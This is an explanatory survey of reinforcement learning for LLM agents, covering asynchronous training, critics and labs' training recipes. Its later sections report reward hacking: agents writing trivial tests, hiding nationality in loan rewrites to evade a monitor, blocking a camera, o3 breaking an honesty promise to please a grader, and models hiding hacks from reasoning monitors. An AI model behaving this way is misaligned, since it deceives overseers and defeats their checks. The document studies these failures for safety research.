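The best measurements of the masking rule come from a smaller model. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Ordinary GRPO reached 54.8% on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, but collapsed after about 160 updates. With the masking rule, GRPO kept improving and reached 70.8%. The rule also replaced the reference probabilities that GRPO had used, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from masking.

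A short lag may need little correction. Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on WebShop. Asynchronous training with a lag of at most one update reached 82.8%, and synchronous training reached 77.3%. The difference is seven of 128 test tasks, with one run each, so it doesn't show that lag helps, but there is no sign that it hurts. They also trained the model with evolution strategies, which try random changes to its parameters. This method tolerated far longer delays, losing 6.3 points when some of the measurements were up to 128 updates old, although its scores were lower than GRPO's to begin with.

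### One rollout per task

GRPO makes policy lag worse because finished rollouts grow older while they wait for the slowest in their group. CompactionRL uses single rollouts for the same reason. GLM-5's agent training compared rollouts in groups. For its successor, GLM-5.2, Z.AI used SAO, a method from Hou and colleagues that generates one rollout per task and trains on it as soon as it ends.

SAO needs a critic because it has nothing to compare a rollout against. Hou and colleagues update the critic twice for each policy update, train it on more data beforehand, and freeze its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. They also skip the observations when computing advantages, so the critic's prediction at the end of one action connects directly to its prediction at the start of the next.

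The ablations indicate how much these choices matter:

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO with masking | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| SAO with masking only | 94.2% | 71.5% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO, critic updated once per batch | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO, attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of recent rewards in place of the critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

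If "masking only" means that the critic lacked the other improvements, switching to single rollouts seems to have gained less than a point by itself, and most of SAO's lead over GRPO came from the better critic. Training on single rollouts without any critic achieved almost nothing.

SAO's lead was smaller on software tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with up to 300 turns per episode, the model scored 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO with masking, and 29.8% after SAO. The gap between the two methods is 14 tasks out of 500.

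In the Turn-PPO experiments, the critic also had to learn faster than the policy. Hou and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's.

Experiments with SAO and Turn-PPO gave opposite results on whether to compute advantages per token or per turn. After 400 updates, SAO scored 66.8% on BeyondAIME with per-token advantages and at most 62.8% with per-turn advantages, while Turn-PPO did better with per-turn advantages. The SAO tests probably put the per-turn method at a disadvantage. Their turn-level critics either averaged their predictions over the turn or used the one at its last token, whereas Turn-PPO's critic makes its prediction just before the model writes. If a good command raises the predicted chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 by the end of a turn, the last-token method uses 0.7 as that turn's baseline, so the credit for the rise goes to the previous turn.

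An agent that learns from real users also gets only one rollout per request, because users don't repeat each request. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. SAO adapted faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference. The task involved no long episodes, so the result provides little evidence about agents that act over many turns.

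### Everything outside the model as environment

MiniMax needed to train one model inside hundreds of agent programs that manage their contexts in different ways. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats everything outside the model's output as part of the environment, including the tools, the memory, and the program that decides what stays in the context. The action is the model's whole output for a turn, and the state is the text in the context rather than the full history.

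Each training example is one such pair of context and output. If the program deletes the first nine turns before the tenth, the example for the tenth turn contains the shortened context. Training doesn't require knowing why the context changed, so MiniMax can train on data from a program whose inner workings are hidden, as long as the program's requests to the model go through MiniMax's gateway. The reward still depends on the whole episode.

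MiniMax calls this an MDP, although an agent with a shortened context faces a partially observed problem. The difference has little effect on the basic gradient formula, which uses only the probability of each output given the context the model saw. It would matter more for a critic, which might have to make the same prediction for two different situations that look alike in the shortened context.

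Separate pairs also repeat a lot of text. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the full record has 100,000 tokens, but the 100 pairs contain about 5 million. MiniMax's trainer therefore processes each shared opening once and branches where the examples diverge. The result is the same as processing the examples separately, but training was up to 40 times faster.

### Rewards for process and speed

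M2's trajectories can run to 192,000 tokens and contain thousands of actions. MiniMax considers an outcome reward too sparse for this and gives each step the reward

r = α × process + β × speed + performance

The process part of the reward penalizes malformed tool calls and mixing languages, and rewards well-structured reasoning. The speed part is higher when the rollout finishes faster relative to a reference time. Three 10-second searches take 30 seconds in sequence but 10 seconds in parallel, so the agent gets a higher reward for running them in parallel. Lamb and colleagues saw similar batching in small models with a turn budget. Clock time is a noisier measure than turns, though, because it also depends on server load.

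A turn's advantage includes only the rewards from that turn onward, minus a baseline, so a malformed call in turn 40 doesn't lower turn 41's advantage. But when the performance reward comes only at the end, every turn gets the same amount of it, as in GRPO. Only the process and speed rewards can then distinguish a good turn from a bad one in the same rollout.

As published, the formula rewards speed whether or not the agent succeeds, unlike the efficiency reward of Sun and colleagues. MiniMax may have a similar safeguard that it didn't publish, or β may be too small for this to matter. The report doesn't give either coefficient or any results from training without the process or speed rewards. Its main ablation for agents tests the effect of keeping earlier reasoning in the context.

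### Separate models for each level of effort

Users of Kimi K3 can choose low, high or maximum reasoning effort, according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine complete models, one for each combination of the three effort levels and three domains (general, agentic and coding). Each problem had a token budget, and exceeding it earned a reward of −1. Moonshot started training with the largest budget, then lowered it to produce the lower-effort models.

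Lamb and colleagues tested this reward as Gate-Neg. It kept small agents within budget but made them succeed less often. K3's falling budget resembles the first phase of training in Sun and colleagues' search experiments.

Moonshot then combined the nine models into one through distillation, in which a student model learns from teachers. The student generates its own rollouts, and the teacher for that domain and effort level scores every token. *GLM-5* gives the formula for a similar procedure:

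advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.4 and the student assigns it 0.1, the advantage is +1.39. RECAP's teaching signal has the same form. Because every token has its own score, distillation doesn't need a group of rollouts, and Z.AI reduced the group size to one for this stage.

Training nine models avoids having to teach one policy to behave differently at each budget, but requires far more training. A single policy trained over a range of budgets gave useful results in Lamb and colleagues' work and in the BudgetMix experiments. Nobody has published a direct comparison at K3's size.

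*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a 552-billion-parameter model, also describes controlling reasoning effort with an exponential penalty on tokens. Like Moonshot, DeepSeek applies distillation after reinforcement learning.

### Agreements and conflicts with the smaller experiments

MiniMax lengthens the maximum context in stages, separately for each kind of task, so that the model learns short tasks first. This is consistent with the smaller experiments by Motwani, Shen and Xi and their colleagues, which all found that some form of staged lengthening helped. MiniMax does not report a run without staged lengthening.

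Large models can also collapse, sometimes for reasons that experiments in small worlds didn't reveal. GLM-5 uses a component that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for the model to read. When Z.AI used fast selection routines whose results could vary slightly between runs, performance dropped drastically after a few updates and entropy fell sharply. The generating and training programs had probably selected different tokens and so computed different probabilities for the same output. A slower routine that always makes the same selection fixed the problem. In the RAGEN experiments, researchers would have looked to the rewards for the cause of such a collapse.

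Results on shortening the history differ more. When Z.AI replaced all but the last five tool results with a short notice, GLM-5's score on BrowseComp rose from 55.3% to 62.0%. In Wang and colleagues' tests on WorkBuddyBench, keeping only the last five steps badly hurt the agent. Z.AI removed only observations, so GLM-5 could still read its earlier conclusions, which may explain the difference. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp when it compacted its context at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when it could read up to a million. The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 comparisons changed the context only during testing, so they don't show how either model would have trained with a different context.

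The developers also disagree about the order of training. Z.AI trained GLM-5 on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general requests, and used distillation to restore skills that later stages had damaged. MiniMax argues that training on domains one after another causes this damage, so it mixes them at every stage. Moonshot trains on each domain separately and merges the results. All three approaches produced strong models.

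Scores of finished models don't isolate the effect of a training method. GLM-5 ended a simulated year of running a vending-machine business with $4,432, the most of any open model at the time, and improved on GLM-4.7 by about 20% on average across eight benchmarks. But Z.AI had also changed the model's architecture, training text, demonstrations and agent environments. For the same reason, measuring the length of tasks a model can complete doesn't isolate the effect of training over many turns. DeepSeek credits little of its progress to algorithms. Its report describes the reinforcement learning as standard practice and attributes the substantive changes in this stage to more and better tasks, environments and data.

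The missing details make the reports hard to reproduce. *GLM-5* gives the group size and clipping limits for training on reasoning problems. For agent training, it omits the masking limits, the number of updates between synchronizations, and the age at which a rollout is discarded. Hou and colleagues publish masking limits for their smaller model. These limits allowed ratios from 0.7 to 6 in mathematics and from 0.2 to 4 in coding. If one model needed such different limits for two kinds of task, those limits are a poor guide for a model 25 times larger.

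## Tests of what outcome rewards teach agents to do and to write

An outcome reward reinforces whatever is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, whether or not it caused the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy, a table of action probabilities trained with GRPO. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the actions that had it tended to be of high quality, and rarer when they tended to be of low quality. The Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait, closely matched these changes.

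Suppose a stock phrase appears in six of ten successful rollouts and three of ten failed ones. With advantages of +1 and −1, the phrase receives a net credit of +3 and becomes more common, even if deleting it would not change any result. Such a phrase does little harm, but behaviour that causes a high score in a way the developers never intended is a bigger problem.

### Hacks that take more than one turn

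Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-action hacks from multi-step hacks, which need at least two actions, none of them enough alone. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Easy tests earn no extra reward by themselves, and a bad program fails good tests, but a bad program paired with easy tests earns the full reward.

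Ordinary training finds such combinations in the same way that it credits a useful early search, by passing later reward back to earlier turns. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests are equally valid, and the agent's program passes half of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, the rewards are:

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Return credited to the tests |
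|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The update therefore favours trivial tests. The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), credits each action only with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Nothing flows back from later turns, so both kinds of test earn 1 unless the overseer prefers one of them. In the notation of PPO, this means setting the discount γ to 0. Setting λ to 0 would not be enough, because the critic's prediction for the next state already includes later rewards.

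The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but from the overseer's judgement instead of from results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state and the two rewards for its current action. The MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

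### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then a program for short Python problems. A language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy, such as tests that all had the same correct output. It scored well in training but badly on a hidden set of good tests, where the MONA agent scored higher despite its lower training score. The researchers trained each agent ten times.

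The model could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this instruction probably affected what it explored. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce such a hack and that not crediting actions for later rewards prevents it, but it gives little evidence of how often the hack would appear in normal training.

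In the second environment, the agent first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than it could have made from the permitted information alone. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application said she was Welsh, the agent's rewrite mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the rewrite mentioned "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality on applications greatly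 reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's score about the same. The MONA agent did roughly as well as an agent can without using nationality.

The monitor did not cause the hidden signal. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that the final reward then reinforced the hints it did write.

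CompactionRL trains summaries on the final reward, so they could in principle develop a private code too. But a programming agent rarely has a reason to avoid stating a file name or test result plainly.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn almost 2 instead of almost 1. Without discounting, blocking the camera increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than about 100 extra steps.

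Here the researchers could vary how many future steps the training took into account. With accurate approval, an agent trained on one step at a time did the task properly, but one trained over a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack. A developer who couldn't detect the hack might struggle to find that horizon, though, because blocking the camera raises the measured reward and would look like an improvement.

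### What the overseer may look at

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues broke this rule in a test on the loan task. After each rewrite, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval score for the rewrite. The hack soon returned, as the agent learned to encode nationality in a tone that the frozen model responded to.

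This result matters for methods that credit individual turns. The process rewards that Jia and colleagues derive from a fixed policy's advantages have the same form as this failed version of approval. GiGPO and turn-level critics also base credit on the final result, and TRACE scores a search by what it returned. All of these methods help an agent find action sequences that raise the measured score, so there is no reason to expect them to prevent multi-step hacks, and they could make such hacks easier to learn.

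In the safest and most restrictive form of approval, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action only if it would help. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to assume that the agent will carry on, and to judge how useful the action looks without seeing what the agent does next. Asking a better-informed judge could lead the overseer to approve a hack without understanding it. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan rewrite and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve the rewrite.

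### The case for training on the final result

MONA gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Training on the result of the game could still reinforce the move, and this was harmless because winning was exactly what the designers wanted.

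The case for end-to-end training is strongest when the agent cannot easily earn a high final score in unintended ways. Search-R1's reward comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because the agent cannot change the reference answer. The case is weaker when the agent influences its own evaluation, for example by writing the tests.

End-to-end training also needs less supervision than MONA. MONA requires a judgement of each action or short group of actions, so a long episode needs many judgements. Larger groups leave more room for a hack within a group. MONA does not prevent hacks that fit in one action, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

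The experiments don't show how much ability a long-running agent would lose under MONA, because the language-model episodes had only two turns and the longer episodes took place on the grid. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, whose hacks developers could probably still detect and correct. They made an exception for developers who train against a monitor and cannot accept even a low rate of hidden failures.

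### Agents that aim at the grader

Besides hacks that work in one environment, an agent could learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This habit is hard to detect because the agent behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More training on such tasks can't remove the habit either, since an agent with it earns the same reward as an agent that is simply trying to do the task as intended.

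Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership values finishing the task by any means. If the copies then differ in the direction of what each was taught the grader rewards, their behaviour depends on their beliefs about the grader. The researchers did not use the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often recognise that as a test.

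They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training. In one coding task, the model had explicitly promised to be honest, and could finish only by breaking the promise. It did so at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
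| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the first set hardly changed its behaviour. The second set made it mostly honest, even though those documents described a leadership that preferred a finished task. The model's honesty evidently depended heavily on whether it expected to benefit from being honest.

To check whether later versions were simply better at applying what they had read, the team tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew during training, while results for pairs of authorities that did not include a grader changed comparatively little. A general improvement in using documents is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the trend was stronger in some evaluations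 than in others, and all the o3 versions came from a single run, so a run with other tasks or with safety training could turn out differently.

Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and by 86 points in a version trained in reward hacking.

Learning to hack can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks where hacking is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work, including a study of Anthropic's production training environments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on overt reward hacks increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. They attribute this to the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. One mitigation is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests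 the shortcut so that taking it no longer conflicts with the instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

Developers train agents on many kinds of task to teach them general skills, and seeking reward is also a general skill. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

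A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, each in one environment, and each update multiplies the odds of every strategy that earned reward there by 1.01. With only one environment, the odds of a habit specific to it and of a general strategy of pleasing the grader both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the updates are split equally among ten environments, the odds of each specific habit grow by a factor of only 2.7, while those of the general strategy still grow by about 21,000. The general strategy could therefore start more than 7,000 times rarer than each specific habit and still overtake it.

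*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. The less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking dominated. The boundary between the conditions where it dominated and those where it didn't was almost a straight line on logarithmic axes.

But trying to do what the user asked also works in almost every environment. The argument explains why general strategies beat local habits, but it does not by itself show that seeking reward beats following the request. Which of these two strategies training favours should depend on how often the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted, and on how likely each strategy was before training. A varied set of tasks with reliable graders might favour both about equally, while even a few easily fooled graders would give reward-seeking an advantage.

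### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the written reasoning

An agent that aims its actions at its grader sometimes says so in its reasoning. In tests of two o3 versions, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of the transcripts, while 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at the grader. A person or program that reads the reasoning can therefore catch some of this behaviour, but only while the reasoning remains informative, a property researchers call monitorability.

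OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could undermine it. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning. The other is controllability, the ability to change what the written reasoning looks like on request. The two abilities have different sources:

| Ability | What increases it |
|---|---|
| Solving problems without written reasoning | Better prediction of text after pretraining, and some changes in architecture |
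| Controlling what the written reasoning looks like | Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models |

Because of the first ability, an action might not depend on the reasoning before it. A blog post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also collects evidence that this ability rises as pretraining improves, so developers would face the problem even if they made no mistakes in reinforcement learning. Neither ability shows that a model hides anything, and OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies for monitorability. However, OpenAI expects them to make more capable models harder to monitor.

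Earlier results on reinforcement learning were more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents improved monitorability as a by-product of training on answers that a program can check.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of whether 13 reasoning models could follow an instruction about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. Across more than 13,000 tasks, no frontier model among them complied more than 15.4% of the time. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, compliance with such instructions fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

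That drop in controllability seems to contradict the November finding that reinforcement learning can increase it. The difference may come from the training tasks. Training only on mathematics does not reward a model for following instructions about style, so the model may lose that ability. Training on many tasks with detailed instructions would reward following them, and the skill could carry over to the reasoning. Neither result supports a general rule that more reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier or harder to control.

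### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Under a pure outcome reward, a model gains nothing by hiding a hack in its reasoning. That changes once the reasoning affects the score. Suppose a hack always earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and a monitor deducts 0.7 whenever the reasoning mentions the hack:

| Behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Hack and mention it | 0.3 |
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
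| Hack without mentioning it | 1 |

With the penalty, acting honestly earns more reward than a hack the model writes about, as intended, but a hack it doesn't write about earns more than either. If the model can hack without writing about it, the update will make it more likely to do so.

Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

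If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that training was reducing hacking.

Pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the final output, so training the output to look good may change the reasoning too. Developers can also apply pressure across several training runs if they read the reasoning to find hacks and then fix the environments where those hacks occurred, because the hacks that survive are the ones the reasoning didn't reveal. OpenAI says it avoids directly rewarding or penalizing the reasoning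 of its frontier models, while MiniMax includes well-structured reasoning in M2's process reward. Rewarding structure is less risky than penalizing the mention of a hack, but it still favours reasoning that looks good to a grader.

Some rewards for reasoning may make it more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which *RAGEN-2* used to test whether reasoning depended on the prompt. Because no monitor judges the text, the model has none to fool. The method improved monitorability in three models that earlier training had left with less informative reasoning, including one trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage.

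A model could easily get this reward by stating its answer at the end of its reasoning, which would make the output very predictable without revealing how the model reached it. The stated answer would still help a monitor that only needs to know what an agent is about to do, such as delete a file. It would help much less with a multi-step hack, where each action can look harmless and the monitor needs to know the plan.
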